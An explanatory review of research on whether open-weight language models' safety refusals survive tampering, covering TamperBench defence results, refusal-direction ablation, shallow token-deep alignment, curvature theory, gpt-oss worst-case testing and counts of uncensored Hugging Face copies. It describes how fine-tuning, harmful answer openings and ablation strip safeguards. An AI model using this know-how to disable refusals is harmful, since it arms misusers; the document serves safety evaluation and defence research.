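TamperBench provides the broadest retest of these methods. Hossain and colleagues attacked five published defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including TAR, RR and LAT, with the same searches they used on undefended models. After malicious tampering, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful requests on average. Four of the five defended models refused about 9% to 13%, and TAR refused 38%.

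TAR is thus the only one of the five whose refusals clearly lasted better. The typical malicious attack worked considerably less well on TAR than on the undefended model. Because StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of zero, TAR's average over these attacks cannot have been above 0.62, while the undefended model averaged 0.85. But the most damaging attack still removed most of the protection, leaving TAR's worst-case score only 0.12 below the undefended model's.

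Answer format explains only a small part of the TAR model's drop in score on MMLU-Pro. In 22% of its answers, the model wrote out an option instead of giving its letter, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had another model mark the answers by their content, the TAR model's score rose only from 0.18 to 0.24. The undefended model scored 0.45, and guessing would give about 0.10.

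Published models might do badly because their developers chose poor settings, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models of eight billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harm after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level. The team's own version of TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and tampering still raised average harm to at least 0.70.

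Some of these failures count less than others against the ideas behind the defences. Ordinary training on CTRL's data damaged Llama just as badly as CTRL did, so the data or the settings may have caused the damage. CRL's inventors designed it to resist hostile prompts and disturbed activations, not fine-tuning. The researchers could not get a benefit from RSN-Tune even with its inventors' code.

Searching for better defence settings improved protection against the weakened attack, in which harmful examples made up 2% of the data, but not against the full-strength attack. The best result was on Qwen3-8B, where Booster lowered harm from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, Booster lowered it only from 0.56 to 0.41, and a tuned version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the capability lost with most of the defences. Booster lowered the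 MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 points before tuning and 8 points after.

### What happened to Triplet

In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues had been more hopeful about one defence, Triplet, which they called a leading method. They went further in the summary of their work presented at the ICLR conference, describing Triplet as often the most robust defence and the best at preserving ability. In the summary of the later KDD version, they name no leading defence and conclude that current ones largely fail.

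The later version of the paper seems to keep the Triplet defence under the name CRL, since one appendix still lists Triplet where the rest of the paper has CRL. CRL uses a triplet loss to make the model represent all harmful prompts alike, which is supposed to stop it from giving a detailed answer to any particular one. In the later results, the published CRL model averaged 0.85 under malicious tampering, the same as the undefended model. Its worst case was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

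The change most likely happened because the attacks became much stronger between the two versions of the benchmark. The choice of judge may also have contributed. When a small model trained to rate answers scored the later ones, CRL kept a slight lead, averaging 0.70 against 0.76.

CRL still did better than the undefended model after benign fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 against 0.35, with almost no loss of ability on MMLU-Pro. That result is useful, though part of the gap may have existed before the fine-tuning, and it supports a much narrower claim than the one made in February.

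### Resistance to one kind of change

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* report that defences built against fine-tuning are weak against other kinds of change, so a model's resistance is specific to the attack used to test it. Baseline refusal was again a poor guide to resistance. On one set of harmful requests, Kuo and colleagues found that a Llama model with a defence called SEAM complied with 2% before tampering and 73% afterwards. With TAR, the same model went from 5% to 26%, and with no added defence it went from 13% to 85%.

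### Does a higher cost deter attackers?

TAR's developers designed it to resist attackers who could afford 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They did not try to stop attackers with far larger budgets, since anyone able to pay for a large share of the original training could build a model without safeguards instead. On this view, a defence is worth having if it makes tampering more expensive, even if tampering remains possible. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may do this in some cases. They compare the idea to safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

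By a rough estimate from the available figures, undoing TAR takes about 300 times as many fine-tuning steps as undoing most ordinary unlearning methods. Che and colleagues undid most of the ordinary methods in no more than 16 steps. The attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated on TAR took 1,000 steps each, and an attacker might have needed five tries, or 5,000 steps. But Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

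The skill an attacker needs is harder to estimate. Qi and colleagues had to study how TAR worked before they found a schedule that defeated it reliably, and many people could not do that. But a standard training program worked better than the developers' own attack code, so an unskilled attacker might have succeeded with the standard program without knowing why.

Sharing is a more serious problem for the argument. A person who removes a model's safeguards can publish the result, and everyone else then only has to download it. The thousands of such copies on Hugging Face show that people do this routinely. The relevant measure for open-weight models is therefore how much effort the most capable and willing person needs to remove the safeguards once, which makes the worst-case score more informative to a developer than the average.

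Attackers who want to misuse a model like Llama-3-8B-Instruct can also use the version without TAR, which is available and much more capable. A defence can significantly hinder attackers only if the protected model is better than the unprotected alternatives, and TAR's losses in ability would remove most or all of that advantage. A developer with a far stronger model than anyone else's might accept a small loss in ability for durable protection, but none of the defences in TamperBench achieves both.

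The case for making tampering harder is strongest where something else also limits what people can do. A company that sells fine-tuning can cap the number of steps, screen the data and refuse to hand over the weights. Unlike a publisher of open weights, it can also mix safety examples into each customer's data, or test and repair the model after every training job. A customer who hides a few harmful examples in a large, harmless dataset is mounting an attack much like the weakened one that Booster resisted so well on Qwen3-8B. Someone who fine-tunes an open model for an innocent purpose isn't searching for the most damaging settings either, so a defence like CRL may prevent some harm there with little downside.

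## Why equal refusal rates can hide unequal resistance

In several of the experiments so far, models that initially refused equally often refused at different rates after tampering. This is unsurprising because a refusal rate describes a model at one setting of its weights, while resistance depends on how quickly refusal falls as the weights move away from that setting.

Let *S*(*θ*) be the average probability that a model with weights *θ* refuses a harmful request. If tampering changes the released weights *θ*\* by a small amount *δ*, then

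*S*(*θ*\* + *δ*) ≈ *S*(*θ*\*) + *g*·*δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

The first term on the right is baseline refusal. The slope *g* and the curvature *H* (how the slope itself changes) determine what a small change does, and the baseline barely constrains either. Suppose two models have a refusal probability of 0.99 and a slope of zero, but their curvatures in the direction of the change are −2 and −200. A change of size 0.05 leaves the first model's refusal probability at about 0.99 but lowers the second's to 0.74.

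When a model refuses with certainty, the baseline does fix the slope at zero, because the refusal rate is at its maximum of 100%, but the curvature can still vary. The rescaled model of Rosati and colleagues is a real example of equal baselines with unequal resistance, since it gave the same answers as the original but relearned hazardous biology more slowly.

This argument shows only that baseline refusal need not predict resistance. Training could still make the two correlate.

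### The best case for a link

Suppose that each model has a hidden margin *m*, which measures how far its tendency to refuse outweighs its tendency to comply, and that

refusal probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

Suppose also that each step of tampering reduces the margin by 0.5. The table shows the effect on two invented models with starting margins of 5 and 10.

| Steps of tampering | Starting margin 5 | Starting margin 10 |
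|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 99.3% |
| 15 | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 50.0% |

The second model is twice as hard to tamper with and its baseline is also higher, so a precise enough measurement of the baseline would predict resistance perfectly. Ordinary tests are far too imprecise for this. Given 300 harmful requests, the first model would answer about two and the second almost certainly none. A tester would need about 450 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the first model fail at least once, and about 66,000 for the second. A judge that mislabels one answer in a hundred would hide the difference. This is an extreme case of restricted range, since both refusal rates are close to 100%. If the models always choose the most likely word, the test is even less informative, because any positive margin then produces a refusal.

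Harder prompts might reveal the margin. If a jailbreak lowered both margins by 6, the two models would refuse 27% and 98% of the time. Another option is to read the margin from the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word, which anyone with the weights can do. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define such a margin for the first word of an answer:

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

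The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, so the margin can keep growing after the refusal rate has reached 100%. Guo and colleagues used the margin to study how one Llama model stopped refusing after fine-tuning. They did not test whether a larger margin before fine-tuning predicts greater resistance.

Even a perfect measurement of the margin would cover only half of the problem, because

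steps to 50% refusal = margin / margin lost per step

A model with a margin of 10 that loses 1 per step lasts 10 steps, while one with a margin of 5 that loses 0.25 per step lasts 20.

Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that describing each model with a single margin is too simple. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned every version on 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca or Dolly, a similar collection. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers, averaged over two runs.

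| Extra safety examples | Llama before | Llama after Alpaca | Llama after Dolly | Qwen before | Qwen after Alpaca | Qwen after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 7.3 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 71.0 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

Both versions with extra training started with a perfect score, but the one trained on 256 examples ended less safe than the one trained on 10,000 all four times. A hidden margin could explain that, since training on 10,000 examples may build a larger margin. It doesn't as easily explain why the version trained on 256 examples also ended less safe than the original model, which started with a lower score. If each model had one margin and lost it at the same rate, a model that started ahead would stay ahead. Either the rate of loss differs between models, or the extra training raised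 the margin on some requests and left it small on others.

The Llama figures should be read with some caution because fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the three Llama versions' MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points, more than TamperBench's utility limit allows. The Qwen versions lost only 3 to 5 points, and the two that started with perfect refusal rates were 5 points apart after Alpaca, compared with 26 points for Llama.

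### Refusals a few words deep

Refusals may disappear so quickly partly because safety training changes so little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared how chat models and their base versions predicted each successive token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, which means the chat models had mainly learned how to begin an answer.

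The opening words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A harmful opening has the opposite effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied forty.

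The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

A refusal test measures only the product of the two probabilities. Suppose they are 0.001 and 0.9 in one model, and 0.03 and 0.03 in another. Both models give a harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If tampering raises the first probability to 0.9 in both models and leaves the second unchanged, the first model gives harmful answers 81% of the time and the other 2.7% of the time.

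Fine-tuning seems to act mainly on the opening of a model's answers. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens produced the largest training signal and changed the most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, which was much stronger for the first five tokens than for later ones. Harmful answers reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning, which is good evidence that much of the safeguard depends on the opening. Like other safeguards built into fine-tuning, the penalty doesn't stop someone with open weights, who can fine-tune the model without it.

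To make refusals less shallow, the researchers further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 65.6% to 19.0% under an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. The model kept nearly all its general ability. But its refusals were only slightly more durable under fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke them.

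This result weakens the case for using harder prompts to measure differences in resistance that equal refusal rates hide. The deepened model would score far above the original on harder prompts, but fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples would still defeat both. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports the same mismatch in a Gemma model that resisted long harmful openings but not brief benign fine-tuning.

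Models can also regain refusals quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring their models back to 0% unsafe answers. Starting each answer with an apology, without any retraining, cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. These two models had the same perfect baseline but differed in how much refusal they lost and how much the apology restored.

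### One direction or several

Refusal also depends on a small part of a model's internal activity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppressing activity along this direction stopped most refusals, and adding activity along it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Most refusal ablation comes from this work.

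If a single signal carries refusal, ablating it may be as easy in a model that refuses 99.9% of the time as in one that refuses 95% of the time. Arditi and colleagues report how often harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded against six of the ablated models, with and without their usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without |
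|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat, 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 Chat, 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 Chat, 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen Chat, 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen Chat, 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen Chat, 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The correlation between the baseline and the score after ablation is 0.97 with the system prompt in place, but 0.53 without it, and anyone who runs the model can delete the system prompt. Six models from two developers are too few to establish either figure in general. They do show how a baseline can seem to predict resistance because both scores include the system prompt's protection, which an attacker would remove. The smallest and largest Llama models had identical baselines but ended 17 points apart without the system prompt.

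Later work disputes the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal, and found that the harmfulness signal can survive a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated separate directions for eleven sets of requests, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Any two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ablating the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of some other kinds of request. Ablating a direction calculated from a mixture of all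 eleven sets suppressed refusals of every kind.

These findings do more to correct the theory than to reassure developers, because one edit still removed most safety refusals, which are the ones an attacker cares about. But if several signals can support refusal, models may differ in how many they have and how well one can replace another, and a refusal rate doesn't measure these differences. They could explain why the two OLMo models that Young compared refused at equal rates before ablation but very different rates after it, though nobody has checked whether the models differ in this way.

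### The same refusals by different routes

Nguyen and colleagues studied how the method of safety training changes the internal mechanism behind a model's refusals. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: by imitating safe answers, by imitating safe answers with written reasoning about the request, and with ORPO. The data came from the same collections, but the ORPO set was somewhat different because the method needs pairs of good and bad answers. They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which components affected refusal.

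In Llama, one attention head, which moves information between words, had the largest role after plain imitation. After training with reasoning, one MLP block, which processes each word separately, had the largest role. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several blocks. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning.

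The three Qwen versions come closest to refusing at equal rates. On 420 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 7.4%, 4.3% and 3.8% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. Yet one late MLP block worked strongly against refusal after reasoning training, while the top blocks supported refusal after the other two methods. The match is imperfect, since the three versions refused 62%, 24% and 32% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Attack success on the Llama versions ranged from 1.2% to 34.3%, so their internal differences could partly reflect how strongly they refused.

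Nguyen and colleagues tested these models with hostile prompts and by steering their activations, without changing any weights. Their results show that similar behaviour can come from different internal mechanisms. It is still unknown which of these mechanisms is hardest to tamper with.

Two attacks can also disable the same model's refusals in different ways. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten openly harmful examples, and separately on ten that changed how the model presented itself. Both attacks raised the model's average harmfulness score from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale. Training on the harmful examples disrupted the internal signal that marks a request as harmful, with the disruption starting at about the 19th layer. Training on the other examples left that signal almost intact but interfered with later stages,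 where the model begins and completes a refusal. A defence that protected only the harmfulness signal might therefore stop the first attack but not the second. In terms of the expansion, a model can be flat in one direction and steep in another, so it has no single level of resistance that its baseline refusal rate could predict.

### Curvature and sudden failure

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the same kind of expansion to explain why benign fine-tuning damages safety. They measure safety by the log-probability of ideal answers and assume that the released model already matches the ideal. The slope is then zero, and for small changes

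loss of safety ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to each change in the weights. They also assume that *F* is large in only a few directions. A random change would then do almost no harm. With 8 sensitive directions among 7 billion weights, only about a billionth of its squared length would lie along them.

Fine-tuning isn't random, and its direction bends as it proceeds. If *v* is the slope of the fine-tuning error and *J* describes how that slope changes with the weights, then after a short training time *t*

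*δ* ≈ −*tv* + ½ *t*²*Jv*

*Jv* may have a component along the sensitive directions even if *v* has none. Movement along those directions then grows with *t*², and the loss grows with *t*⁴ because it depends on the square of that movement. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16, compared with 4 if training had pushed along those directions from the start. A developer could see almost no effect for a while and then a rapid collapse.

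Springer and colleagues prove this as a lower bound on the damage early in training, provided that training bends towards the sensitive directions. They describe fragility as an intrinsic property of fine-tuning, but a theorem with that condition doesn't support such a general claim. Their main experiments check that *F* is concentrated in a few directions, not that damage follows a fourth power. The bound's prediction of resistance depends on sharpness, bending and time, but not on baseline refusal, because the theory assumes that every model starts at the ideal.

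Guo and colleagues also found that curvature for refusal was concentrated. The leading directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusal, compared with 27% for science questions. But their safety training made the curvature for refusal about a hundred times smaller across most of the network. By this measure, the flatter safety-trained model should have been harder to disturb, yet 100 everyday examples still broke its refusal behavior.

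Saturation could explain the puzzle. In the hidden-margin model, curvature measured from refusals, as Guo and colleagues measured it, is proportional to

(1 − refusal probability)² × (sensitivity of the margin to the weights)²

Raising the refusal probability from 90% to 99% cuts this a hundredfold, even if the margin is as easy to move as before. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, curvature at the released weights, like the refusal rate, can miss differences in resistance to tampering.

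After fine-tuning, curvature for refusal in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold, while curvature for science questions rose 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the damage lies mainly in the last layers. They also restored 96.9% of the original margin by copying the final layer's activations from the undamaged model. This restoration is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next word, wherever the damage occurred.

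### Have internal measures predicted resistance?

Measuring refusal after larger changes to a model's released weights might reveal differences in resistance that equal refusal rates hide. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models. Refusal rates stayed about level at first and then dropped abruptly, a pattern they call a *safety basin*. Their VISAGE score is the average percentage of harmful requests a model refuses across random changes of up to half the size of its weights.

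Peng and colleagues compared the score with compliance after harmful fine-tuning in two models. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After a hundred examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The score ranked the models correctly, but so did their compliance rates before fine-tuning (0.2% and 2.5%), and a random ranking of two models is right half the time. Elsewhere, the paper gives Vicuna's score as 77.4.

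There are deeper reasons to doubt the score. It averages over a region centred on the unmodified model, so it includes baseline refusal. It also uses random directions, which Springer and colleagues argue almost entirely miss the few that matter. Finally, it can depend on the system prompt. Removing the prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

Springer and colleagues propose an *overlap score*, which estimates how far a particular round of fine-tuning has moved a model along its sensitive directions:

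overlap score = *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*

They calculate it on a compressed version of the weights. On two small models, it mostly separated harmless datasets from damaging ones when fine-tuning changed all the weights, although it misplaced one dataset. It showed no clear relationship with harm when fine-tuning trained only a small add-on. Calculating it requires *δ*, so someone has to run the fine-tuning first. It also ranks datasets rather than models.

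Their results suggest that ranking models may be the wrong goal. The table gives average harmfulness from 1 to 5, with all weights trained.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, 1.7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The two models started with similar refusal rates. Llama ended up far safer than the other model after training on mathematics, but less safe after training on harmful examples. No single score for each model, internal or external, could have ranked them correctly in both cases.

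So far, nobody has shown that any of these measures predicts resistance across a varied set of new models. VISAGE has been correct for one pair of models, the overlap score compares datasets rather than models, and the first-word margin is untested as a predictor. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* linked internal changes to recovery, but only among versions of one Llama model.

A proper test would fix the formula in advance, apply it to models from developers who did not help design it, and then tamper with those models at a stated budget. About 20 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. The formula would have to predict resistance better than baseline refusal does, and better than briefly tampering with each model and measuring how fast its refusals fall.

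## What is tested before model weights are released

Developers of open-weight models have often published only baseline refusal results, if any safety results at all. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public reports of three large developers. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 showed low compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Alibaba nor Meta had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

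### OpenAI's worst-case test

In its August 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals. It considered a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left general ability intact. It then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

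One of the biology tests shows why a model that still refuses is hard to assess. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released model always refused, so its score of zero measured only refusal. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, partly because it had gained new skill.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often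 by a small margin. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference, because the unmodified gpt-oss never refused the test tasks. Extra training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

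These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The quantity that mattered for the decision was roughly

added capability = capability of the tampered model − capability of the best model already available

This formula omits baseline refusal because the attacker removes it. Tamper resistance would matter only if removing the safeguards cost more than the attacker could spend, and Casper and colleagues estimate that it costs far less.

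The comparison with o3 supports a narrower conclusion than the formula does. Nobody outside OpenAI can download o3 or strip out its refusals, so attackers did not already have an equivalent. The comparison shows only that gpt-oss fell short of a model OpenAI had itself judged to be below its "High" risk level.

Developers can ignore resistance to tampering only while the tampered model is not very dangerous. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached the "High" level, OpenAI would have had to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that attackers could not remove. The company expects even small open-weight models may reach that level, and says releasing them safely will probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks. It also warns that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, even if no single release seems to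 add much.

gpt-oss had a second safeguard. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in its pretraining text by about half. To see whether this mattered, it removed the refusals of o4-mini, a closed model trained without the cut, and compared the two. They did about equally well in biology, as they did on general tests, so the cut had no clear effect. It was much milder than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, and even thorough filtering proved cheap to undo in protein models.

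### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to make this kind of before-and-after test easy to run on any open-weight model. Their measure combines what a model knows with how willing it is to help:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

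The accuracy test takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model cannot lower its score by refusing. The compliance test uses 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automatic judge classifies whether the model complied.

The study tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It removed safeguards by refusal ablation or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, and also tried benign fine-tuning. The toolkit could not produce usable ablated versions of the smallest Qwen model or the largest Llama model. The table covers biology, and its last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

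| Model | Complies as released | Complies after ablation | Dangerous capability after ablation | Gap after ablation | Gap after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2% | 67% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0% | 98% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 39% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 18% | 99% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
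| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3% | – | – | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 74% | – | – | – | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 75% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 43% | 99% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 20% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 21% | 98% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The main finding is that the gap widens as models get larger. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so larger models, which have more knowledge, can provide more harmful information once they stop refusing. Testing only the released versions would not reveal this. As released, the smallest and largest Llama models complied with 2% and 3% of the requests, but after harmful fine-tuning the largest had twice the effective dangerous capability of the smallest.

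The table supports the point about capability better than the point about the gap. Dangerous capability after ablation rises with model size in both families, apart from small differences among the largest models. But the gap after ablation is widest for the 8B Llama model. Both 70B models have smaller gaps because they already complied with more requests as released. In Qwen2.5, much of the gap's increase with model size comes from the smaller models refusing less as released. As with the other change scores, a developer could shrink the gap by releasing a model that refuses less.

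The compliance figures give mixed evidence on whether baseline refusal predicts resistance to tampering. The 8B Llama model refused every biology request as released and Qwen2.5-7B refused 57%, but after ablation they complied with 98% and 99%. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama still complied less often than Qwen, with 73% of requests compared with 98%. However, the training settings differed between models, and fine-tuning also made Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions considerably worse, so the attack on Llama may have been less well tuned.

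These tests show that the models have little resistance to a small attack budget, but they do not measure how much effort it takes to remove the refusals. The fine-tuning runs lasted between 4 and 62 steps, and their length did not depend on when the model stopped refusing. A gap near zero may mean that the safeguard held, that the model had hardly any safeguard to begin with, like Qwen2.5-1.5B, or that it knows nothing dangerous.

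Multiplying the accuracy score by the compliance score adds some uncertainty. A model that answers the harmless accuracy questions well may still do badly on an actual request for help with a weapon, so the measure could overstate the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guessed every answer and agreed to every request would still score 0.25.

### Releases in 2026

Hacking ability has since become a large part of what developers and outside testers report. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published the model's scores on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), these included 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai first let selected security partners use the model under controlled conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes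 Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for safety testing because of the model's hacking ability. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't limit how people can modify the weights after release.

Government institutes test some of these models too. In July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and describes its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI later found that another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at hacking. Britain's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models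 released in the first nine months of 2025.

With gaps that short, reassurance based on low capability does not last long. In August 2025, gpt-oss failed every unaided task in OpenAI's simulated networks. Thirteen months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model could build complete, working exploits on its own. The tests differed, but OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss would be much harder to make for a model like GLM-5.3.

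Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple attacks bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it can add filters to its closed models that an open-weight developer cannot enforce, so the results partly reflect the difference between closed and open-weight release. In separate tests, according to Stokel-Walker, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. That result measures compliance after tampering and does not show how much work the removal took.

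The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed expert review, calls technical safeguards for open-weight models immature. It mentions pretraining filters as a more robust option and notes that people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable their safeguards.

### Counting modified copies

It is easier to establish how many people remove models' safeguards than how hard it is to do so. Stokel-Walker's figure of 6,500 counts models on Hugging Face in July 2026 whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Casper (2025) had already put the number at about 7,000 in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* by searching for similar words. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports more than 6,000 models with refusal ablated, up from about 600 in 2024.

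The totals vary partly because many uploads are copies of others. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 12,360 relevant Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026. Only 3,471 held original models with their safeguards removed. Another 8,164 held compressed versions of such models, which run on ordinary computers, and the rest held merged models or training data. Taking down an original leaves the repackaged copies in place. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, but others remained. Developers therefore have to do their worst-case testing before release.

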